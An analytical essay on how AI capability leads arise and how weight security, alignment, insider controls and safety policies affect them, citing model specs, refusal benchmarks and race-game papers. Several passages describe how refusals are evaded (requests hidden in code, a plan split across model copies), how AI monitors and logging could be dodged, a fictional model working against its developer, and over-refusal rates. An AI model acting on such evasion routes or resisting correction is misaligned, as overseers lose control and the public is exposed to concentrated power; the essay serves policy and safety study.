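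It is harder to establish how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it "part of the reason". The official has a reason to emphasise distillation, since it supports American restrictions, and people close to the developers have a reason to play it down.

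In the leakage model, if distillation accounted for 0.15 of a total leak of 0.25, stopping it would raise the gap from 4 baseline months to 10. If it accounted for 0.05, the gap would rise only to 5. Developers could learn which figure is closer by blocking distillation and watching whether the Chinese companies fell further behind. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects something like that loss of ground. He argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves.

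Two limits make it unlikely that distillation explains everything. It cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and developers still need advanced computing power. A rival can also distil only from models it can use. If copying from public models were the only leak, the gap would settle at

$$G = H + \frac{d}{k}$$

where $H$ is the internal-external gap in baseline months. The imaginary developer's best public model is 12 baseline months behind its internal one, so with $d$ at 1 and $k$ at 0.25 its lead would settle at 16. It could lengthen the lead further simply by releasing its models later.

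This case supports the weak claim because it shows that a leader can protect its weights while rivals catch up in other ways. It counts somewhat against the strong claim. If rivals have been closing the gap mainly through distillation and their own engineering, better weight security has probably done little to widen today's leads. It could widen future leads much more if developers kept their best models internal, because rivals could no longer learn from those models' answers and theft would be one of the few quick ways to catch up.

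### Why theft can make matters worse

Theft of model weights reduces the leader's advantage by giving a second party the same power. Unlike the developer, the thief may have no monitoring, public policy or outside reviewers.

Suppose the leader has a 3% chance each year of causing a catastrophe with its model, and a less careful thief has a 10% chance. If the two risks are independent, the total after the theft is

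$$1 - 0.97 \times 0.90 \approx 12.7\%$$

Even if a rival with the same model restrained the leader, as someone who favours a balance of power might argue, and this cut the leader's risk from 3% to 1%, the total risk would still be about 10.9%. With that reduction, the theft would make the world safer only if the thief's own risk were below about 2%.

Theft of the weights can lower the total risk if the leader is the main danger. Suppose the leader alone poses a 20% risk, and a thief who became its rival would restrain it enough to cut that to 5%. Even if the thief added a 10% risk of its own, the total would fall to 14.5%. A country that expects the leader to dominate it might well make this calculation. So might citizens who fear a coup, although they would have little reason to expect a foreign government or a criminal gang to protect them.

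Theft could also speed up the race. The rival could use the stolen model in its own research, and the leader would have less time for testing. Legislators might then face two companies working at double pace instead of one. A leader that expected to lose its advantage soon would also have a reason to use it now, by launching a cyberattack or forcing a favourable deal on its rival.

A secret theft creates a further danger. RAND notes that most intrusions by skilled, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. During that time, the leader might make demands as if it were far ahead, while its rival knew that the two were nearly equal. Such hidden strength is the other reason Fearon gives for wars that neither side should want. A rival that caught up openly would also remove the leader's advantage, but the leader would know it was gone.

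### When security steadies the situation

How protecting model weights affects a lead depends mostly on whom the security keeps out. Up to security level 3, it stops criminals, terrorists and disgruntled employees. No government would feel safer if these groups had the model, so the case for security at these levels is close to decisive. At levels 4 and 5, security also stops rival states, so the same measures that prevent a dangerous theft may preserve one country's advantage.

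Securing model weights against states is most stabilizing when rivals have other ways to keep up. If rivals can use the leader's public models, read its research and make progress of their own, weight security prevents a sudden transfer of power and the gap stays limited. Weight security does more to preserve the lead when the leader also keeps its best models internal, publishes little and speeds up its work with automated research. A rival could then expect to fall steadily further behind, and it might consider a larger attack if security also protected the leader's project from sabotage.

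Reducing a lead is still a poor reason to leave the weights unprotected. A developer cannot choose who steals the model or when, and cannot take it back. If it wanted to reduce its lead, it could instead publish a safety technique or release a model with protections in place, deciding each time what to share. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that whether spreading general AI advances helps or harms society is "highly contested", so even deliberate sharing needs a justification for each advance.

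Security also protects the public less when only one company has it. Google writes that some precautions lose much of their value to society unless all relevant developers adopt them. A thief who wants a powerful model can go to the least secure company that has one. If four companies had equally good models and each faced an independent 5% chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 19%. With a single leader that had the same security, the chance would be 5%, so having one company ahead can reduce the risk of theft.

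### Rivals in a shared safety regime

Anthropic suggests one way to separate protection against careless actors from protection against competitors. It writes that members of a credible safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". On this view, the reason to keep a model from a competitor is that the competitor might use it dangerously. Once credible rules bind the competitor too, the developer no longer needs to lock it out for safety reasons, although the developer may still want to protect its trade secrets and profits.

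A regime against stealing model weights would do little to reduce the security developers need unless nearly every capable state joined. Developers cannot easily build defences that stop one foreign intelligence service and let another through. If American and Chinese developers joined but one other state with top-level hackers did not, they would still need to keep that state out, and the same defences would keep them out of each other's systems. If every such state joined, the strongest remaining attackers might be criminals, and security level 3 could be enough.

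Such a regime would also need a way to verify that its members were following the rules, which means letting outsiders see some of what companies now keep secret. Its rules would have to cover the size of a lead as well as carelessness, since a member 15 baseline months ahead could meet every security and alignment standard.

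## What alignment and insider controls do to a lead

Weight security affects who has the leading model, alignment affects what the model will do for those people, and insider controls affect which of the developer's staff can direct it. Either alignment or insider controls might stop a developer from abusing its lead, and Anthropic recommends insider controls that bind even the chief executive. These two are therefore the best candidates for a safeguard against a developer's own power.

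### Three meanings of alignment

An aligned model may do any of these things:

- *Obey its developer*, whatever the developer wants.
- *Follow published principles* that outsiders can read, even when a particular employee or customer wants something else.
- *Refuse to help with power grabs*, including its developer's.

One model can obey its developer, follow published principles and refuse power grabs most of the time, since a developer can want its model to follow a document and can include a rule against power grabs in that document. The three kinds of training lead to different behavior when the developer orders something harmful. An obedient model complies, and a model that follows published principles complies unless they forbid the act. Only a model trained to refuse power grabs might stop its developer from taking over a country.

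Obedient models make a lead more usable, because a developer that trusts them can spend less time checking their work. Suppose a research task takes a person ten days. An AI system finishes it in one, but the developer suspects sabotage, so its staff spend four days checking the result. The task then takes five days, and research runs at twice the old pace. If the developer trusted the system enough to check for only one day, the task would take two days and research would run at five times the old pace. A four-month lead over a follower on the same path would then equal 20 months of research at the old pace instead of 8.

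The leader would gain much less if it published its alignment methods and its rival adopted them immediately, because both would speed up together. Alignment work also uses staff and computing power that could have gone into making models more capable. But developers seem to withhold work from models they cannot trust or contain. OpenAI paused Astra workloads in August, for example, although it was worried mainly about the model's hacking ability, not its loyalty. This gives modest support to the strong claim that alignment helps a lead grow.

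### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

A document that Anthropic calls a constitution describes how its Claude models should behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, finds that the most striking part of the constitution is its treatment of conscientious objection. Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to replace the check on coups that soldiers and officials have provided.

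Under the constitution, legitimacy depends partly on whether people gain power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. A company that builds a better model than its rivals would usually meet these criteria. Claude would therefore help with the research that creates a lead, and object only to some of the ways its developer might use that lead.

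A rule like this could make a coup much harder, but it does little about the other ways a lead causes harm. A rival state cannot inspect how Anthropic trains its internal models. Even if it could, it might find that those models would help an elected American government gain a lawful military advantage over the rival. The rule also does not give legislators any more time.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instead makes promises about the company's conduct, in an overview meant mainly for human readers. OpenAI says it will not allow anyone to use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, to undermine human autonomy, or to erode participation in civic life. It also writes that "Humanity should be in control of how AI is used".

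The Spec ranks the model's instructions in a *chain of command*. Its fixed rules come first, followed by other instructions from OpenAI, instructions from customers who build products on its models, instructions from ordinary users, and defaults that anyone can change. Even OpenAI's messages to the model cannot override the fixed rules. An executive who wanted the model to ignore one would have to get the Spec changed or use a differently trained model. Either would be harder than typing an instruction, and more people would probably find out.

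OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company does not want models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding morality for everyone. This is a serious objection to relying on a model's conscience, since the developer shapes that conscience too. But a model can refuse to help with coups without being free to pursue the good of humanity in general. OpenAI already trains its models to refuse to help with bombs, whatever the user thinks of the rule.

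OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, reorganising it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the red lines and the chain of command essentially unchanged, but welcomes a new section under which models should support oversight, correction and shutdown. Models should also flag any evidence that someone has compromised oversight, which could expose an executive who had tampered with the company's monitoring.

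The same executive could also exploit the duty to accept correction by presenting the removal of an inconvenient refusal as a correction. Claude's constitution contains a similar tension, because Claude may decline to take part in something wrong but should not resist retraining. Both companies have a good reason for this, since a model that resisted retraining whenever it judged its developer illegitimate would be very dangerous if its judgement were bad.

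In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition helps to prevent concentrated power, and they favour limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Competition can do this only while rivals are close enough to check the leader, so it is weakest when one developer has a large lead.

### How often models refuse

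*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 models, half American and half Chinese, responded to 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user gained power without anyone else losing any, 14.5% of those in which someone else lost power without the user gaining any, and 23.6% of those in which the user took power from others. For this last kind, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the victim was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society.

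The models therefore treat taking power from a society as more serious, but they still helped more than half the time. Even a perfect model would help with some requests, since taking power from someone can be as ordinary as winning a promotion. The requests also named no methods, such as violence or fraud, that would give the models a reason to refuse. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have raised or lowered the refusal rate.

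Two of the results matter for a developer with a large lead. Whether the user was a newcomer or already dominant had no detectable effect on how often the models refused power grabs, although the user's existing power had a modest effect across all power-shifting requests combined. A good safeguard would be most careful with users who are already dominant. The models also had about twice the odds of refusing a power grab when users introduced themselves as AI agents. That might slow a plot inside an automated company, where agents would give each other many of the instructions, but a plotter could tell the agents not to mention that they are AIs.

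A refusal by a model is also worth less than a refusal by a person. An officer who declines to join a coup can warn the government, while a chatbot that declines usually just ends the conversation, and the plotter can ask another. If five models each had a 41.3% chance of refusing and their decisions were independent, the chance that all five would refuse is

$$0.413^5 \approx 1.2\%$$

Real models probably refuse many of the same requests, so the true figure would be higher, but the plotter still needs only one model to comply.

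Models are more likely to refuse a request that is openly authoritarian. The political scientist Andrew Hall built *The Dictatorship Eval* to test how models respond to such requests. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) adapts it into 96 requests covering military coups, election manipulation, press censorship and five other categories. Live in the Future's blog post *The Alignment Tax* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests on Hall's test, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none. If those numbers are right, a developer can get its models to refuse most of these requests if it wants to. But when Hall hid the request in code, every model he tried complied.

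Hall also warns that the test cannot show whether someone inside a leading AI company could use special access to get more out of a model. This case matters most for a capability lead.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and refuse to help people resist illegitimate power. *Blind Refusal* (2026) measures how often models help users get around bad rules. When the rules came from an illegitimate authority, Grok-4 helped 70.3% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 53.9% and the base version of GPT-5.4 7.0%. Claude helped 2.9% of the time in the control condition, so it clearly distinguished between the two conditions, while GPT-5.4 mostly refused in both. After a successful coup, models that refused this often would be more useful to the new rulers than to their opponents.

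### How a developer could get round a refusal

A developer can use models that its customers never see. In the comments on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (2025), a reader imagines a company with a public chatbot and a more powerful internal model that automates its research, security and lobbying. A public commitment to democracy provides little reassurance if the internal model has instructions to serve the company. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem and advises developers to consider internal tools that are less restricted than their products. Such tools can have ordinary uses. For example, researchers testing whether a model can design a weapon need a version that will not refuse.

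The developer can also retrain the model. It has the weights, the training software and staff who know how to remove a refusal. If anyone discovered the change, the developer would have to explain why the model no longer followed its published principles. But outsiders cannot test a model that is only available internally, so the internal-external gap makes the change easier to hide.

Neither trick is necessary if each step of the plan looks lawful. Suppose a company wants to make a government dependent on it. It asks one copy of its model to draft a bid for a contract to run the tax system, another to write a proposal for safety rules that only the largest companies can afford to meet, and a third to prepare advice for ministers. None of the copies sees the whole plan, and each does what could be ordinary consulting work. The PowerBench requests stated the user's aim openly, which a company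 that wanted help would have no reason to do.

A developer could try to train models to notice such patterns, or have one model review the work of all the others. The developer would still have to decide when ambition becomes illegitimate, and it would have a stake in the answer. A model that objected to any increase in its developer's power would refuse most of the company's ordinary work.

### What insider controls would catch

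The insider controls Anthropic recommends would combine an internal usage policy with compartmentalization or monitoring to stop staff from getting around it. They would cover everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". These controls are the strongest counterexample to the argument because they would guard against the people who run the developer.

Suppose a chief executive wants to use the company's best internal model to break into a rival's network. Logging would record the request, and an AI monitor could read the log and raise the alarm. If the monitor has a 50% chance of detecting each forbidden request, a plot that needs ten of them has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of going undetected. These controls work only if the executive cannot edit the logs and the alarm reaches someone willing to act on it.

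*Compartmentalization* divides access so that no one person can carry out every step. The chief executive might have no access to the unrestricted model, and the engineers who can retrain it might be unable to deploy the retrained version. To misuse the model, the executive would then have to recruit several people, any of whom could expose the plan.

*Multi-party approval*, a common practice in security, requires several people to agree before anyone can take a dangerous step. If three of five approvers must agree, and each independently has a 10% chance of approving something they should not, the chance that the request gets through is

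$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}(0.1)^i(0.9)^{5-i} \approx 0.9\%$$

With a single approver, the chance of approval would be 10%. But if the chief executive chose five loyal approvers, each with a 70% chance of agreeing, the request would get through about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for just one of them. The protection comes from having approvers who are independent of the executive.

If these controls worked, they would make it very hard for a few senior people to use superhuman AI in secret, which is one of the most frightening uses of a lead. The earlier finding that no developer has a safeguard against power shifting to itself therefore needs a qualification, because Anthropic recommends a safeguard against an individual inside the company capturing that power. But the lead would be the same size, and a rival state or an unprepared legislature would have as much reason to worry.

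Anthropic has not promised to adopt all these controls on its own, but it does plan the logging. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes the company's first roadmap, in which Anthropic aimed to be moving towards complete logging by January 1, 2027, and thought automated research might arrive as soon as early 2027. It announced that it had met the threshold for automated research in November 2026. Mowshowitz calls the threshold's safeguards good but not central, because none deals with very rapid gains in capability. That complaint is mainly about losing control of superintelligence, but it applies equally to a developer's lead.

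Colleagues who speak up are another protection. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. If a report is about the officer responsible for the policy, at least one board member must receive it. The policy does not require this for reports about the chief executive, though the board gets quarterly updates on reported breaches.

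Compartmentalization can also weaken this protection. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy called for sharing unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now requires sharing them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic made the change because the company is growing and some of the information is very sensitive. This makes leaks less likely, but fewer people can notice if the published version leaves out something important.

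### Breaking the rules and changing them

Insider controls enforce the company's rules, so they are much better at stopping an executive who breaks those rules than at stopping a company that acts within them. The table shows how the three controls would respond to five possible acts.

| Act | Logging | Compartmentalization | Multi-party approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer secretly removes a model's refusals | Records the change | Limits who can reach the training systems | Blocks it unless colleagues agree |
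| The chief executive uses an internal model to attack a rival, against policy | Raises an alarm, if the executive cannot suppress it | Forces the executive to recruit others | Blocks it unless colleagues agree |
| The board sells one government exclusive use of the best model | Records an authorised decision | Little effect | The company already has approval |
| The company rewrites its usage policy to allow the attack | Records the new policy, then treats the attack as permitted | Gives access under the new rules | The company already has approval |
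| The company keeps its best models internal for longer | Little effect | Helps to keep the models secret | The company already has approval |

Insider controls would probably stop a chief executive acting alone from attacking a rival's network. If the whole company adopted the attack as policy, the same controls would help carry it out in an orderly way, and the attack would do just as much damage.

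A developer that changes its rules still faces some checks. More people have to know about the plan, and some may resign or talk to journalists. Anthropic promises that its contracts will not stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Most private computer break-ins also remain illegal whatever a company's usage policy permits. These checks depend on employees' consciences and on courts, and they are weakest when the government approves of what the company is doing or when the act is lawful, as keeping a model internal usually is.

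### Who directs Anthropic

Insider controls enforce whatever the company has decided, so it matters who can decide for it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy make most decisions about risk and also propose changes to the policy. The board approves these changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but does not need the trust's consent.

The trust's main power is to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic designed it so that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and might put the public interest ahead of profit. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. The trust is now better informed than under the version of the policy that Mowshowitz reviewed in February. But Anthropic can still change the policy at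 any time, as he complained, though the board must agree.

The founders have their own power through a special class of shares. The trust and the founders can restrain each other when they disagree. But if they agree on how to use the company's lead, nobody else inside Anthropic has the formal power to stop them.

Suppose the executives wanted to use internal models for something that the internal usage policy forbade. The safety framework recommends that developers have such a policy but does not specify who may amend it. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* finds a similar gap in the constitution, which does not identify who is in charge of changes or who must approve them. A Lawfare commentary on the constitution asks where the power to confer constitutional authority really lies. Unless the board had reserved these decisions for itself, the executives might be able to change both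 the policy and the constitution on their own.

The trust could replace directors, and the new directors could overrule or dismiss the executives. If the trust took three months to discover the change, choose new directors and have the decision reversed, a company working at double pace would have made six months of progress at the baseline pace. The trust would have to act quickly, using information that comes mostly from the executives it is meant to check.

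Anthropic has more internal checks than an ordinary company, whose directors answer to shareholders alone. OpenAI lets anyone on its staff propose changes to its Spec and requires people from many parts of the company to approve the final version. But in both cases, everyone with a formal say belongs to the company or to a body it created, which excludes the foreign governments, competitors and citizens whom a lead would affect.

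### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes what could happen if alignment succeeded and a few people kept control. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its research and finds evidence that its best model is working against the company. A small committee of company leaders and government officials must decide how to respond. In one of the two endings, called "slowdown", the committee restricts the model and brings in outside researchers. OpenBrain then replaces the model with systems whose reasoning people can read, and uses them to build a superintelligence that stays under human control.

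OpenBrain's lead over other American companies grows during the slowdown. The US government fears losing its advantage over China, so it makes the trailing American developers hand over most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The extra computing power lets the company be more careful, but its nearest domestic rivals can no longer compete.

The scenario then turns to whose orders the aligned systems will follow. The document that governs their behaviour is vague, but seems to place the company's leadership at the top of the chain of command. Some of the people in charge are tempted to take power for themselves. In the end the committee controls the superintelligence, and the future turns out well for most people largely because its members use their power with some restraint.

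The story is fiction, and its writers do not recommend the course it describes and consider its assumptions about alignment optimistic. But they are forecasters who worry a great deal about misaligned AI, and even their hopeful ending leaves a handful of people with more power than any government has ever had. Good insider controls could stop one committee member from giving the systems secret orders, but they would not restrain the committee as a whole, because the approval they require is the committee's own.

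## The case for holding a lead and spending it on safety

OpenBrain can be careful in that ending because no other American company is close enough to overtake it. Many people who worry about AI generalize from situations like this. They argue that some developer will always be in front, and that a careful developer with a comfortable lead is much safer than several developers almost level with each other.

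Suppose a developer finds signs that its newest model is sabotaging research, and needs three months to find out why. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the developer can stop work, investigate and still be three months ahead. If the rival is two weeks behind, stopping means losing first place to a company that may never have looked for sabotage, so the developer will be tempted to fix the visible symptoms and carry on. On this view a lead is itself a safeguard, because in a close race even a well-intentioned developer lacks the time to investigate.

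Automated research makes the time a lead provides more valuable. A company that is four months ahead, and whose AI systems do safety research ten times as fast as before, could stop making its models more capable for those four months and do what would once have been 40 months of safety research. If it could trust those systems with the work, it would benefit from the same speedup that makes a lead so alarming to everyone else.

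### A race in which a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this intuition as a simple game. Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

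A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is the teams' *enmity*. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't care who wins, while teams with an enmity of 1 consider another team's success as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one always wins, but its lead over the second team, $\Delta$, limits how careful it can be. The second team can accept defeat, which is worth $s(1-e)$ to it, or win by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, which is worth about $s - \Delta$. It has no reason to cut its safety as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

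$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

or 1, if the lead is larger than the enmity.

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.4. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8 and stay ahead, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, even though neither team has become more reckless by nature.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk before anyone knows how large the lead will be. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5 whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

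| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

With five teams, the top two are likely to be closer together, so the risk in the bottom row rises. The researchers were surprised that knowledge could add to the danger. But real developers know a good deal about their own models and much less about their rivals' internal models, so the middle row probably describes them best. In that row, full disclosure would lower the risk from 56% to 42%. Among bitter enemies, disclosure could raise the risk. If two teams had an enmity of 1 and their capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, it would rise from 33% to 42%.

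The game supports the case for a lead only as long as enmity stays fixed. Any working AI counts as a success in the game, even if the winner uses it to dominate everyone else, so the harms of a destabilizing lead can enter only through enmity, $e$. Rivals may well mind losing more when the leader is further ahead. A lead of 0.2 with an enmity of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.5. If both double, to a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the safety level is still 0.5.

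Lower enmity lets a team with a lead of any size put more into safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same game to study a promise by developers to share enormous profits, which would presumably make losing less painful. If the promise cut the enmity between two fully informed teams from 0.5 to 0.25, the chance of disaster would fall from 42% to 23% without any change in their capabilities.

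### Followers who are dangerous too

Only the winner's precautions matter in Armstrong and colleagues' game. In reality, a follower can also train a dangerous model, and the leader's caution does not make that model safer.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this as a race between three labs. They start with AI that automates machine learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gains from finishing early, but its research adds to a risk of catastrophe that all three share. In the main scenario, which is an illustration, not a forecast, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a rule limiting the share of computing power they spend on making their models more capable, they would finish in 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%.

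An ordinary lead looks small next to those figures. The common rule adds 51 months, and a four-month lead would cover less than a tenth of that. Near racing speed, an extra month of delay by all three labs lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If only one lab took the extra month, the direct effect would be less than one percentage point. Its rivals might slow down in response, but Gan finds that they would match only part of the delay, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

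Gan also concludes nearly the opposite of what supporters of a lead do. If every lab immediately published what it learned about making models more capable, nobody could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep a lot private. The race also starts with the labs level, so it does not directly test what a company already well ahead could do.

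*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, one of which may start ahead. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, while safety improves independently at a steady pace. Danger arises only when the more capable firm's capability exceeds the safety level. The leader can therefore use its lead to pause until safety or its rival catches up.

Whether it wants to depends on four quantities. Let $\lambda$ be the effective rate of disaster from racing and $g$ the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed. Let $\alpha$ be how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profits, and $\beta$ how strongly its rival's capability lowers them. A safe joint pace can last if

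$$\lambda \geq (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

and an endless race can last if

$$\lambda \leq (1-g)\alpha$$

where "last" means that neither firm would gain by changing its own behaviour. If $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1 and $g$ is 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both outcomes are possible, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

In one example, $\lambda$ is 0.9 and a leader slows down until its rival draws level. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe. If the rival keeps racing, slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 relative to its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. The difference is only about 1.5%, but a firm that cares only about profit will race. Such a firm also never slows down when safety is very far behind, because waiting for it to catch up would cost too much, even though this is when the public would most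 want the leader to slow down. Supporters of a careful leader are counting on a developer that also cares about harm to the public and would therefore slow down more readily.

### Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead

Anthropic's policy includes the idea of using a lead for safety. In the first of three commitments that depend on competitors, listed in an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it is clearly ahead when it reaches the automated-research threshold. The commitment ends once Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

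The clause lets Anthropic use its lead to delay development for the sake of safety. If Anthropic were four months ahead when the duty began and stopped all work on more capable models, it could resume when its rival caught up four months later, even if the safety argument was not ready and the risk was still uncontained. If it regarded a lead of less than one month as insignificant, it could resume after three months. The clause therefore never requires Anthropic to fall behind. That limit is reasonable if the company that would take the lead is less careful, but not if the model is too dangerous for anyone to build.

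The duty to delay is also harder to trigger than to end. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it can resume as soon as it no longer believes it is ahead. Competitors keep their best models internal, so clear evidence may rarely exist. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the clause applies and will have to use its judgement.

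The other two commitments do not require a delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, the kind of race that worries people most. Under the first, if every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match their precautions, and delay if it has to. Under the second, if a competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it, though not necessarily by delaying. In cases the list does not cover, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

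Besides buying time for safety work, the clause might also limit the lead itself. Anthropic counts the destabilization of global systems as a catastrophic risk, so a lead that was about to provoke a war or leave one company able to dominate a government would seem to qualify. Anthropic would then have to show that this danger was contained too, or delay. Delaying would itself reduce the danger by letting rivals catch up. On this reading, the clause lapses at about the right point, because a lead is probably no longer destabilizing once it stops being significant.

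This reading is hard to rely on because Anthropic asks only for an argument "along the lines of" its industry recommendations, which do not mention the company's own power. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would normally decide what that phrase requires, so they would be judging whether their own success had become a catastrophe. Anthropic could settle the question by adding a sentence that requires the argument to cover the effects of its lead.

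### Karnofsky's defence

The clause replaced a much broader promise that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. That promise implied a pause whenever risk was unacceptable, though Anthropic could opt out if competitors did not take similar precautions. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company used to start with strong precautions and weaken them if others lagged behind, but now it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Because a lead is now one of the main conditions for extra caution, people inside the company have a safety reason to want one.

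In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of the policy, argues that it is bad for responsible companies to slow down alone. He writes that some companies not far behind the frontier would see another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, and would probably find it easier to raise money and hire staff.

He also expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince anyone else that they are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could not rule out that its models would help people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped work in that position would appear to be raising a false alarm.

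Security gives Karnofsky another reason not to promise to pause alone. He sees no plausible way to protect models from state-backed hackers within about two years unless Anthropic pauses, potentially for years, or prioritizes security so heavily that the effect is much the same. A lead of several months would run out long before the work was finished. This also weakens the case for relying on a lead, because the most important precautions may take far longer than any lead would last.

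Karnofsky also argues that a lead helps a company bargain. Companies that expect to win have little reason to accept limits on everybody, so the leader is often "the most credible party to offer or advocate a draw". This use of a lead competes with the one in Anthropic's clause, because each month the leader spends on caution brings its rivals closer and makes a draw look more like something the leader needs. A company that wants to bargain therefore has a reason to save its lead, and it can always tell itself that the right moment has not come yet.

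Karnofsky expects little from the clause. He writes that the commitments about competitors are mainly there to signal Anthropic's intentions, and that their benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small. He also does not believe that any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. He allows that developers far ahead of all the others might slow down somewhat, and that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances. But Karnofsky led the work on the policy, and since he expects so little slowing from policies of this kind, outsiders should not count on this one to make a leader stop.

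### A lead held by democracies

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei argued that a coalition of democracies, rather than one company, should hold the lead in AI. The coalition would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and limit its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use even a temporary advantage to gain military superiority, while offering to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped the remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

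A lead held by a coalition of elected governments answers one objection to a company's lead, because elected governments have a better claim than a chief executive to decide how to use such power. The lead is also explicitly a means of putting pressure on rivals. The offer to share benefits faces the commitment problem, since a dominant coalition could withdraw it.

Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that this strategy is fundamentally flawed and harms American national security, whatever one's ethics or politics. *Current Affairs* objects that portraying democracies as locked in battle with autocracies makes an arms race seem necessary. Supporters can reply that the race exists however it is described. Even so, it is easier to use the coalition's lead to justify moving fast than to use it to proceed cautiously.

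Suppose two American companies are two weeks apart, and both are eight months ahead of the nearest Chinese developer. The leading company can stop for only two weeks before its American rival overtakes it. The companies can use the full eight months only if they stop together, which takes an agreement or a law. Export controls that lengthened the lead over China to a year would not let either company stop for longer on its own.

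In January 2026, Amodei himself wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it was "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems were mature enough to wield such power. He did not exempt democracies in that passage.

### Trust and track records

A leader can slow down even if no one trusts it, but how much this improves safety depends on what its rivals do. A rival can slow down too if it believes that the leader has really slowed down and will not use its lead to dominate. Otherwise, it will use the time to catch up.

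*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how much two firms must trust each other to stop racing. Each would rather stop if the other stopped, but neither can be sure that the other is the kind of firm that ever would. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race to ruin. When trust is high, an endless race between two firms willing to stop becomes very unlikely. Better monitoring does not always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop.

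Company leaders have described much the same problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

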